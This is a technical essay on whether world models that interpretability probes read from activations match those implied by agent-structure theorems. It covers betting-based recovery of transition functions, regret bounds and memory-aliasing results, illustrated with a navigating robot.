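# Does information that a probe can read from a network count as the world model that agent-structure theorems require?

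## Agent-like behaviour, internal structure and the reading of activations

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Examples include chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners and language models that operate a computer. Many researchers suspect that an agent that does well across many situations must contain some description of its surroundings, commonly called a world model.

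Two lines of research, one mathematical and one experimental, have taken up that suspicion, and both report finding world models. In the mathematical line, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent determines an approximate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. In the experimental line, researchers record the numbers that a trained neural network computes while it runs, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read facts about the environment from them. When the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the network has a world model.

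Whether the experiments confirm the theorems depends on what "world model" means in each, and the two meanings differ more than the shared phrase suggests.

### Behaviour and structure

Suppose a small robot drives around a flat whose floor has 25 squares. At each step it moves one square north, south, east or west. Someone names a destination, such as the charger, and the robot drives there. The robot's *policy* is the function from its observations so far and its goal to its next action. Two robots that always make the same move given the same observations and goal have the same policy, even if their circuits work differently.

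The robot could be built in two ways. The first version has a lookup table with 600 rows, one for each pairing of a current square with a different destination, and each row holds a direction. The second has a floor plan and a search routine that traces routes across the plan and picks the shortest. If the table's entries are copied from the planner's choices, the two robots behave identically. They differ in structure, which is the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by the research group Dovetail, gives a simpler example, x + x and 2x, which are the same function computed by different steps.

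No amount of testing in the original flat could tell the two robots apart, but they differ in how much correction they need when the flat changes. Suppose a bookcase now blocks the doorway between the kitchen and the hall. The planner needs one correction to its floor plan, replacing the door with a wall, and every route through that doorway changes at the next search. In the table, the doorway is implicit in many rows, and correcting one of them leaves the others steering the robot into the bookcase.

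Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) gives a reason to care about structure: two systems can perform equally well where they were trained but differently elsewhere, and knowing how they work helps to predict where they will differ. Dovetail's page goes further, claiming that agent-like structure *implies* agent-like behaviour in new situations. That seems too strong, because even a planner fails in the parts of the flat that its floor plan gets wrong.

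Behaviour alone cannot rule out a lookup table, because some table reproduces any finite set of observations. Behaviour and program size together sometimes can, because a program that computes a function has a fixed length, while a table grows with every input it has to cover. Harwood calculates that a table of N input–output pairs whose entries all differ takes up at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with the best possible compression. That is about 22,000 bits for a thousand pairs and about 42 million for a million. (The robot's table would compress much further, since its rows hold only four different directions.) A program that answers correctly on all the tested inputs and is smaller than this bound is not a table, though it might still compute some other function that agrees on those inputs.

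Other tests check for other structures, such as memory. *When Does External Behaviour Imply Internal Structure?*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, notes that an agent with no memory will fail in an environment where it has to repeat the last number it saw.

One commenter on Harwood's post objected that the choice between a table and an algorithm almost never matters as much as which algorithm is used, and that nearly all real programs mix tables and algorithms. Harwood did not dispute this. It is probably the right way to think about trained networks, since one part may work like a table and another like a map. Anyone making a claim about structure then has to specify which part they mean.

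### The conjecture and its history

The *agent-structure conjecture* is the claim that systems which behave like agents across many situations probably have agent-like internals, such as a world model and a search process. Similar ideas are older, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks opposed them in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. The conjecture's current form dates from August 2019, when Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists his post and those that followed it.

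Garrabrant had already considered lookup tables and did not accept them as a refutation. Something has to fill in the table, and running an agent is perhaps the only practical way to fill in a good one. So he allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program's causal history instead of in the program itself. The table robot fits this version, since a planner produced its rows.

John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) is more demanding. It adopts a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a proof. The hoped-for proof would show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system grows or optimizes harder. Wentworth later added that the steering must be *robust*. Without this condition,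 a virus that makes a whole population cough might satisfy the premise. One commenter argued that the condition excludes the virus because immune systems and vaccines eventually stop it.

Wentworth also specified what should count as finding these parts. A search process takes in any problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it, though it need not try out actions one by one. A world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Each must be a subsystem that exchanges information with the rest of the agent only through those inputs and outputs. This separation makes the claim one about structure. Wentworth gives "no credit" for a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had a model. A proof that assumes an environment with no hidden state also gets no credit, because the everyday world is full of hidden state.

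Alex Flint answered with a construction that challenges the separation between modelling and planning. Suppose an agent fits a world model to its data and then improves a plan against that model, both by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each improve a score). A second agent could instead draw a batch of candidate world models at every step, score each against the data, and adjust its plan using all of them, weighted by score. It should reach the same plan, though generally with more computation, but its memory never holds a world model that sums up the evidence so far. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most *efficient* version of such an agent must keep modelling and planning separate. If he is right about the construction, any true version of the conjecture probably needs a premise about efficiency.

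Alex Altair's attempted formalization, from April 2024, includes such a premise as a limit on program length. Altair starts with a class of environments and a class of policies, where a policy is a program and not just its input–output behaviour. The procedure is to run every policy in every environment and discard those that perform poorly. Lookup tables can perform well enough to remain, so Altair also discards long programs. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. The hoped-for theorem would assign each remaining policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1 and guarantee that it is at least 1 − ε. Here ε depends on the running time, the shortfall from ideal performance and the permitted program length, and it should shrink towards 0 as runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal.

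The conjecture is plausible only if the environments are varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a robot that follows the left-hand wall always gets out, yet nothing about it is interestingly agent-like. Altair acknowledged that he had said what type of mathematical object each piece was without defining most of them, so he did not yet have a statement that could be true or false. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* accordingly describes the conjecture as "pre-formal".

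People still disagree about whether agent-like behaviour even roughly implies agent-like internal structure. In *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), the pseudonymous writer niplav argued that the language models of early 2026 were capable "without apparent agent structure". On this view, they resemble an enormous table of short computations that the network combines as needed. Commenters replied that a model which writes out long chains of reasoning can search step by step, regardless of what happens in a single pass through the network. niplav had already conceded that such chains complicate this view. Neither side had a measurement of internal structure to support its position.

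### Measuring from outside and from inside

An outside observer can measure how well the agent does. *Regret* is how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, and the best possible policy reaches the charger before the battery dies with probability 0.8. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.6 has a regret of 0.25, because its success probability is a quarter lower than the best possible. Richens and colleagues call this fraction the "failure rate", and their main theorem assumes a limit on it for a whole range of goals. This assumption concerns only the agent's competence, not what it is made of.

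Researchers look inside a network by examining its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The robot's network, for example, might take in a camera image and a destination, compute 64 intermediate numbers from them, and use those numbers to compute a direction. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict some fact from the activations. To predict the robot's position, the researcher would record the 64 numbers and the square the robot stood on at several thousand moments, fit a weighted sum of the numbers for each square, and test the predictions on moments not used in the fitting. If the predictions are accurate, the robot's position is *decodable* from its activations.

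Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this procedure into a definition. Write w for a state of the world, α for the process that turns the world into the network's input (the robot's camera), f₁ for the part of the network that turns input into activations, and g for the probe. Let φ be the simplified description of the world that the researcher has in mind, such as which square the robot occupies. The activations contain a world model, in their sense, when

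g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds for the states in question, at least to a good approximation. Both g and φ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, since one could take any function g whatever and declare its output to be the model. Even with it, probes can mislead.

A successful probe does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe reads. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. While the robot is in the kitchen, the researcher alters the 64 numbers so that the probe's output becomes "hall". If the robot then makes the turn that would be right from the hall, its decisions depend on the encoded position. If it drives on as before, the network may not use the encoded position, or it may hold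 a second copy that the edit missed.

Li and colleagues describe a real network that was trained to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

### Three things called a world model

Li and colleagues require only that the activations encode the current state of the world, and they explicitly leave the effects of actions to later work. Such an encoding is a *state representation*. The robot has one if its 64 numbers determine which square it is on.

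The *transition function* of an environment gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean any approximation of this function whose error stays within a stated bound. An internal encoding of such an approximation is a *dynamics model*. The robot's dynamics model would encode that driving east from the kitchen doorway leads into the hall nine times in ten and leaves the robot where it was one time in ten, because its wheels slip. An encoding of the robot's current square does not contain these probabilities, nor can the robot's location be determined from a complete list of transitions.

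Another kind of model is a *model the agent consults when deciding*. The planner robot has one, because its search routine uses the floor plan to check where each move would lead before choosing a route. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a descriptive part, which predicts an action's results, from a normative part, the planner, which queries those predictions and picks an action to serve some objective. Wentworth's version of the conjecture requires this arrangement.

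An agent can have a dynamics model without using it. If engineers also train the robot's network to predict its next camera image, but the part that steers receives nothing from the part that predicts, the network encodes how the flat responds to the robot's movements, yet the robot's choices don't depend on that encoding. A robot can also use a state representation without any model of what its moves will do, as when its activations encode its current square and it turns left or right from there by fixed rules. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise treats the form of the state representation, the modelling of dynamics and the way an agent uses its model as separate ways in which designs vary.

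The different uses of "world model" conflict in the case of lookup tables. Li and colleagues remark that one could write a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a "model" of the game. Richens and colleagues, however, prove their theorem for any agent that is competent enough, regardless of architecture. A table robot with enough rows to handle long, compound goals satisfies their premise as well as the planner does. By their definition it contains a world model, though it contains no floor plan. Do the theorems prove that an agent must have a state representation, a dynamics model, or a model that it uses when deciding? And which of these does a probe detect?

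## What the theorems extract from a competent policy

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's choices determine a dynamics model, but not that the agent has a state representation or uses a model when it decides. In their proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets on how its surroundings behave and notes where its choice flips. Because this procedure uses only the agent's choices, the result covers many kinds of agent but reveals little about their internal workings.

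### The environment and the goals

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The robot's flat satisfies this last condition only if nothing irreversible can happen there. A staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb would violate it, and so would a battery that can run out in the corridor.

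A basic goal specifies a situation to bring about (a state, an action or both) and a time (now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline). Basic goals can form a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charger, and the number of basic goals in the sequence is its *depth*. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or", so the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

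On every composite goal up to some depth, the agent's regret must not exceed a bound δ:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable P(success)

The theorem's only other assumption about the agent is that it doesn't choose at random. The agent need not have the consistent preferences that classical theorems about rational choice assume.

### Reading a probability from bets

Suppose the floor has become more slippery, so that driving east from the kitchen doorway takes the robot into the hall with probability 0.7. An observer who does not know this number picks a whole number k from 0 to 10 and gives the robot a composite goal with two branches:

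- move north now, then drive east from the doorway ten times and reach the hall *at most k* times; or
- move south now, then drive east from the doorway ten times and reach the hall *more than k* times.

The opening move commits the robot to one branch and has no other purpose. Between attempts the robot may have to find its way back to the doorway, but the goal sets no deadline and every state is reachable, so some policy gets back with certainty by trying again after each failure. Navigation therefore costs nothing, and the best chance of success depends only on the ten attempts. The number of times the robot reaches the hall, X, follows the binomial distribution:

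P(X = r) = 10! / (r! (10 − r)!) × 0.7^r × 0.3^(10 − r)

Near the middle of the range, the two branches have these chances:

| k | "At most k" | "More than k" | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6, and on "at most k" from k = 7 onwards. It switches at the median of the distribution, which depends on the hidden probability. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula that turns the choices into an estimate. Let n be the number of attempts and q_k the probability that the agent bets on "at most k". Then

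p̂ = (1/n) × [ (1 − q_0) + (1 − q_1) + … + (1 − q_n) − 1/2 ]

For an agent that never randomizes, the terms in q count the bets on "more than k". The robot places seven of these bets, for k = 0 to 6, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

The true value is 0.7, and ten attempts don't allow a much better estimate, because an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. With 100 attempts it would switch at k = 70, and the formula would give 0.695.

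The procedure uses only the robot's first move in response to each of eleven goals, so the observer never has to watch the robot attempt any of them. Repeating the procedure for every combination of a state, an action and a next state gives the whole transition function. In a flat with 25 squares and four moves, there are 2,500 combinations, most of which are impossible.

### How large the error can be

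An agent with some regret may place the wrong bet, but only when the two branches are fairly close. It can bet on "at most k" only if

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k)

and the mirror image of this condition applies to "more than k". In the example, a robot with a regret below about 0.38 has to switch exactly where an optimal one does. A robot with a regret of 0.5 could get k = 6 or k = 7 wrong, which would move the estimate to 0.55 or 0.75. It still could not get k = 5 or k = 8 wrong.

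The general bound follows from the same conditions. Write k* for the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k". The conditions imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for an optimal agent. So k* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then bounds the distance between k* and the average number of successes, np. Dividing by n gives Theorem 1, with k*/n as the estimate:

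|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

A bet on n attempts has depth 2n + 1, because the opening move is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. For an optimal robot and ten attempts (depth 21), the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.145. With a hundred attempts, the maximum error falls to 0.046, and lowering it to 0.01 requires 2,100 attempts.

Deep goals constrain even poor agents. In a thousand attempts, the chance of 600 or fewer successes is less than one in a billion, so a robot that bets on this outcome fails almost every time, which violates any regret bound noticeably below 1. However, the estimates can miss rare transitions. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing some outcome, an optimal agent bets that the outcome will never occur when the goal involves fewer than 693 attempts, so the estimated probability is zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents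 with limited horizons need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

The theorem as stated requires competence at all composite goals, whose number grows doubly exponentially with depth, although its proof uses only the bets. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reduces the requirement to goals that join just two sequences. It also covers agents that choose at random, provided that their regret is below one half. Some such limit is unavoidable. An agent that picks a branch by flipping a fair coin and then pursues it perfectly wins each bet with probability one half, so its regret on the bets never exceeds one half, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

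Nayebi limits the average regret over the bets instead of the regret on every goal. For one choice of constants, the average error is at most 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Unlike in Theorem 1, deeper goals alone cannot bring this bound to zero.

One might also doubt that anyone would want an agent to pursue such goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) accepts the assumption as valid but finds this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues expect other sets of simple tasks to work too, but identify none beyond composite goals.

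### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. It shows that even a perfect policy for all such goals places no limit on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so an observer who sees only the policy can't rule this environment out, whatever probabilities from 0 to 1 the actions share. An agent that picks the best action for an immediate goal reveals which action makes the outcome most likely, but not how likely it is. The long bets avoid this problem because both branches involve the same action. The agent has to judge whether a high or a low count of successes is more likely, which depends on the probability itself.

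So an agent can master any number of single moves without having a dynamics model in this sense.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration.

They used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a transition has probability 0.7, ten successes in a row (probability 0.028) are slightly more likely than three failures in a row (0.027), but less likely than two (0.09). An optimal agent therefore switches from betting on failures to betting on successes when the run of failures reaches three, and solving for the balance point gives an estimate of 0.72.

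For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. At every depth and every amount of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case regret was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The error nevertheless fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agents kept their average regret to 0.04. Nayebi's theorem, which requires only low average regret, gives a reason to expect this.

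The result is better evidence that the recovery procedure works than that agents without a built-in model acquire one. These agents were model-based, and each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to choose its bets. Using only the bets, the procedure recovered roughly what the agents had learned. Ten thousand steps give about 100 observations for each of the 100 state-action pairs, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves an average error of about 0.03. The error that remained at great depth therefore probably came from the agents' estimates, not from the procedure.

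### What kind of object the procedure recovers

The theorems extract a dynamics model, and the observer supplies the state that each bet is about. Richens and colleagues call this a world model because an agent can plan with it. They contrast this usage with papers that use the term for a state representation, such as a board-game position read from a network's activations.

A *recovery map* is a procedure that turns a policy, or a set of activations, into a description of the environment. Richens and colleagues fix their map in advance, using the same bets and the same formula for every agent and environment that the theorem covers, so nobody has to train it or label examples. A researcher has to fit a probe to a particular network, by contrast, which can leave it unclear whether the network or the probe holds the information. Their map also needs no access to activations, so it would work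 on a system whose owner keeps the weights secret.

Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true only in a weak sense. Each bet is a separate run of the network, with its own goal as input, its own activations, and one choice as output. The estimate of 0.65 combines the choices from eleven runs. The proof doesn't require the activations of any single run to encode 0.7 or anything close to it.

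Suppose a robot chooses its actions from a table with one row for each bet. At k = 6 it looks up "south", at k = 7 it looks up "north", and the probability exists only as a pattern across the rows. If the robot were a network that worked this way, a researcher could probe its activations while it drove to the charger and find no trace of the transition function. That result would not contradict the theorem.

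Richens and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, and not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. Nor do they draw conclusions about what the agent *knows*. Their method can also miss a model that is there. An agent might have an accurate dynamics model but plan so badly that it violates the regret bound, in which case a probe could succeed where the bets fail. (They have their own doubts about tests that intervene on activations, which they think risk circular reasoning.)

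### Is the model in the policy alone?

Richens and colleagues say that the policy is the only input to their algorithm. Harwood and colleagues say that the extraction takes the policy "and the knowledge that it is well-performing". Both descriptions are correct, but the difference matters for the claim that the agent *contains* a model. What follows is an interpretation of the theorem, not part of it.

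Suppose someone moves the robot, unchanged, to a carpeted flat where driving east from the doorway works 95 times in 100. The robot makes the same choices between bets, so the procedure again returns 0.65. But the robot is no longer competent, since its bet on "at most 7" now wins only about 1 percent of the time. The policy alone determines the estimate, but the estimate's accuracy also depends on the flat, so the theorems have to assume competence to conclude that the estimate is accurate.

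An observer who knows that a robot's policy is optimal, but not what the policy is, also learns nothing about how slippery the floor is, because an optimal policy exists for every degree of slipperiness. The observer needs to know both the policy and that it is optimal to narrow the probability to between 0.645 and 0.741.

The agent, not the observer, probably still supplies the model, or at least the observer supplies no more of it than with any other representation. The planner's floor plan would also become inaccurate if someone moved the robot to another flat, but that wouldn't show that the floor plan had never been inside the robot. The observer also can't interpret the choices in whatever way produces a good match, because the goals determine what each bet means.

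Still, a policy need not contain a coherent model. A robot that always moves north bets on "at most k" every time, so the procedure assigns a probability of zero to every transition. Since the probabilities of all possible next states must add up to one, an observer could reject this result without seeing the flat. The robot on the carpet would pass the same check, because its answers are consistent with one another and describe the flat it came from.

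Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the theorem that suits this case. They replace success in the real environment with success according to the agent's own model, and the procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. As they say, this amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model, so the variant is not evidence that it has one.

A competent agent's policy therefore contains the numbers. The claim that they describe *this* environment assumes that the agent is competent, which has to be established separately.

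### Causal models, bits and good regulators

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) derive a model from an agent's ability to cope with many changes to its environment, rather than from competence at many goals. The agent makes a single decision in a world of variables that influence one another, and it knows what has changed before it decides. Each basic change, called a local intervention, alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as adding a constant to it.

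If the agent decides optimally under every random mixture of these changes, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its payoff. When the agent's regret is small, errors in the recovered graph and probabilities grow in proportion to it. In the proof, the observer again finds the point where the agent's decision switches, here by varying the proportions in which two changes are mixed.

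This version assumes that the decision does not alter the variables that determine the payoff. Labelling X-ray images fits this assumption, since the label does not change the patient's bones, but driving a robot around a flat violates it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, and applies it to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

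Coping with changed environments takes more knowledge than pursuing varied goals. Suppose a state has two parts, and one causes the other within the same moment. An agent that knows the transition function can plan for any goal, but that function generally doesn't determine which part is the cause. Richens and Everitt's agent, which has to cope with changed environments, must also know which part is the cause.

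Harwood and colleagues ask how much a policy reveals when it is optimal for only one goal, maximizing reward over time, in an environment where some states give more reward than others. They initially treat all possible transition functions as equally likely. If the environment has n states and m actions, learning which action is optimal in each state then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

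For 25 states and four actions, this comes to 50 bits, which is little compared with the 2,400 independent probabilities that define such an environment. The proof uses symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies, and swapping the labels of the actions shows that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Identifying the optimal policy therefore reduces the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

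Writing down the policy also takes exactly 50 bits, since it assigns one of four moves to each of 25 states. A table listing only these moves contains everything the theorem guarantees, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

Harwood and colleagues' result is compatible with Theorem 2, although it covers agents that maximize reward over a single step, as long as they might start in any state. Theorem 2 concerns what an observer can rule out with certainty, and the environments in its proof, where all actions have the same effect, have probability zero under Harwood and colleagues' starting assumption.

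The oldest theorem in this family is also the weakest. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. According to Richens and colleagues, they actually showed that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. They then counted the policy itself as the model, even though it might assign the same action to every state. For example, if full power is always best for heating a house, a heater that always runs at full power would count as a model of the house.

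John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that their definition attributes internal models to systems that do not use them. Virgo and colleagues, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a replacement theorem in which an outside observer interprets the system as having beliefs that it updates. They accept that the resulting model may be trivial.

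The bets that Richens and colleagues use rule out constant policies. A robot that always moves north bets on "at most 0" at k = 0, and wins about six times in a million. Nayebi attributes the weakness of the good regulator theorem to its short horizon, because a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a goal requires many coordinated steps. Nayebi also applies similar bets to agents that cannot see the full state, and derives limits on what they can forget while still performing well.

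## What the theorems demand of an agent's memory

The robot in the flat has so far always seen which square it is on. Richens and colleagues assume this in their theorem and leave open what an agent must learn about facts it cannot observe. An agent can respond to a fact it cannot currently observe only by using information it has kept from its past, so a theorem about hidden facts can constrain an agent's memory as well as its choices.

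Suppose a sign at the front door shows each morning whether the charger is at the left or right end of the hall. The robot passes the sign, drives down a bare corridor and stops at a junction, where its camera shows the same picture every day. If its policy depends only on the current picture, the robot turns the same way every time. To do better, it needs an internal state at the junction that depends on what the sign showed.

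A *history* is everything an agent has observed and done so far. A *belief* is the probability of each possible state of the world, given the history. Researchers have known since the 1970s that an agent can act optimally while remembering only its belief. Nayebi points out that a belief is sufficient for good decisions but not necessary, since an agent might reach the same decisions another way.

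### Bets on future observations

Nayebi again uses bets to find out what is necessary, this time on what the agent will observe rather than which state the world will be in. A *test* is a sequence of actions and the observations that count as success, such as "turn left, drive two squares, see the charger's green light". After a history h, a test T has some success probability p_T(h). The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, the actions are carried out regardless of the bet, and the agent wins if it bet correctly. The success probabilities of all the tests in a collection make up the *predictive state*, which serves a similar purpose to a belief but is defined only in terms of actions and observations.

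*Memory*, in this framework, is any function M of the history through which the policy acts:

π(bet | h, T) = π(bet | M(h), T)

In a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time, M(h) could be the list of numbers that the network passes from each step to the next. An agent *aliases* two histories when it gives them the same memory state.

The regret of a bet depends on how far the test is from a coin flip. Let m be the distance between p_T(h) and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent places the worse bet. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m, so the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best by 2mw. Dividing by the best chance gives

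regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

"Best" here means the best bet given the history, so the agent incurs no regret for events that no memory could have predicted. (*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) measures a different loss, the shortfall from an agent that sees the full state.)

### The cost of aliasing

Nayebi's Theorem 5 concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation, like two mornings at the junction. An evaluator draws a pair (h, h′) and a test at random. The test is a *witness* for the pair, with margin γ, if p_T(h) is at least 1/2 + γ and p_T(h′) is at most 1/2 − γ, so that the two histories call for opposite and fairly confident bets. The *witnessed aliasing mass*, q, is the probability that the agent aliases the pair it faces and the test is a witness. *Pair-regret* is the agent's regret averaged over both histories and over the evaluator's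 draws. The theorem is

pair-regret ≥ q × c(γ) / 2, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

To prove this, suppose an agent aliases h and h′. It then bets yes with the same probability b after both. It is wrong with probability 1 − b after h and b after h′, which averages one half for any b. On a witness test, regret is at least c(γ) times the probability of a wrong bet, so the average regret on such a draw is at least c(γ)/2. These draws make up a fraction q of the total.

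Suppose the sign at the front door is correct three days in four. The test "turn left and see the green light" succeeds with probability 0.75 after a left sign and 0.25 after a right sign. The margin is 0.25, and c is 1/1.5, or 2/3. A robot that forgets the sign and always bets yes has no regret after a left sign. After a right sign it wins with probability 0.25 where 0.75 was possible, a regret of 2/3, so its average regret is 1/3. Flipping a coin doesn't help, because the robot then wins half the time and has a regret of 1/3 after either sign. If 30 percent of the evaluator's draws combine an aliased pair with a witness test of this kind, the pair-regret is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, even if the robot bets perfectly on every other draw.

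The same inequality gives an upper limit on forgetting from a measured regret. At this margin, a pair-regret of 0.02 means the witnessed aliasing mass is at most 0.06. But if only 5 percent of the evaluator's tests are witnesses, the mass cannot exceed 0.05, so the robot could forget the sign completely and stay within the limit.

An agent can forget some differences between histories without incurring regret. If the green light is 90 percent likely after one history and 60 percent likely after another, yes is the better answer after both, so an agent can alias them without regret on that test. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

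Earlier experiments are consistent with this. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on several tasks with hidden state, including a maze with a corridor and a junction much like the robot's. They estimated how much information the networks' internal states carried about the belief. During training, this information increased for the facts that mattered to good decisions and decreased for the others.

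### What a probe should find

Under Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the transition function may exist only as a pattern across many separate runs. Theorem 5 applies within a single run and requires that, after each history, a competent agent be in a state that lets it place the right bet. A researcher can use a probe to look for such states.

Read literally, though, the theorem requires very little of a neural network. A list of 64 real numbers will rarely be identical after two different histories, so even an untrained network may alias almost no histories. The requirement is stricter for some choices of M, which can be any function through which the policy acts, including one that keeps only the agent's betting probabilities. Suppose the agent's average regret over two histories is 0.1 on a witness test with margin 0.25. Its average probability of a wrong bet is then at most 0.1 ÷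 (2/3) = 0.15, so its probabilities of betting yes after the two histories must differ by at least 0.7.

The difference in memory must therefore affect the agent's later computation. A trace of the sign that never affects the robot's bets would not meet this requirement, although a probe might be able to read it.

The memory need not be compact or contain any predictions. A robot that records every camera picture, and works out its bets only when someone offers them, aliases nothing. Nayebi calls the required memory "belief-like", but it only has to preserve the distinctions that a belief would. It can preserve more, and the agent can compute the probabilities later or not at all.

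The theorem also doesn't specify where in the memory a distinction lies, or whether a linear probe can read it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that trained networks can have a memory that such probes miss. Their networks read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30, then a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. The marker is the same observation after every sequence, so the internal state at that moment has to distinguish the sequences.

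The smallest networks, with states of 48 and 64 numbers, repeated 95 and 97 percent of sequences without error. Yet neither linear probes nor probes with extra layers could read the sequence from the 64-number states. These networks represented each symbol by a direction and its position in the sequence by a magnitude, roughly as the number 372 holds three digits in one quantity. They output the symbol with the largest magnitude, received it back as input, removed it from the state and moved on to the next. A probe that removed one symbol at a time in the same way read the sequence almost perfectly.

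The networks also used this code. When Csordás and colleagues swapped one symbol for another at the appropriate magnitude, the smallest networks produced the altered sequence 83 and 87 percent of the time. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked in these networks, but they worked 91 and 100 percent of the time in the largest networks, with 512 and 1,024 numbers. A shortage of space may therefore explain the unusual code. The task is also simple, and it is unknown whether large networks use similar codes for harder tasks.

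### The same distinctions in different codes

Nayebi also asks when two competent agents must have the same memory. Label each test, after a given history, "yes" if its success probability is at least 1/2 + γ, "no" if it is at most 1/2 − γ, and "undecided" otherwise. The list of labels is the history's *decision profile*. Corollary 5 assumes three things about both agents and their evaluation:

- Pair-regret approaches zero.
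- Each agent's memory is *minimal*, meaning that histories with the same decision profile always share a memory state.
- Whenever two histories have different profiles, the evaluator has some chance of drawing a witness test for them.

Both memories then sort histories into the same groups, at least among the histories that the evaluation covers. They agree "up to invertible recoding", meaning that one fixed function converts the first agent's memory states into the second's, and another converts them back.

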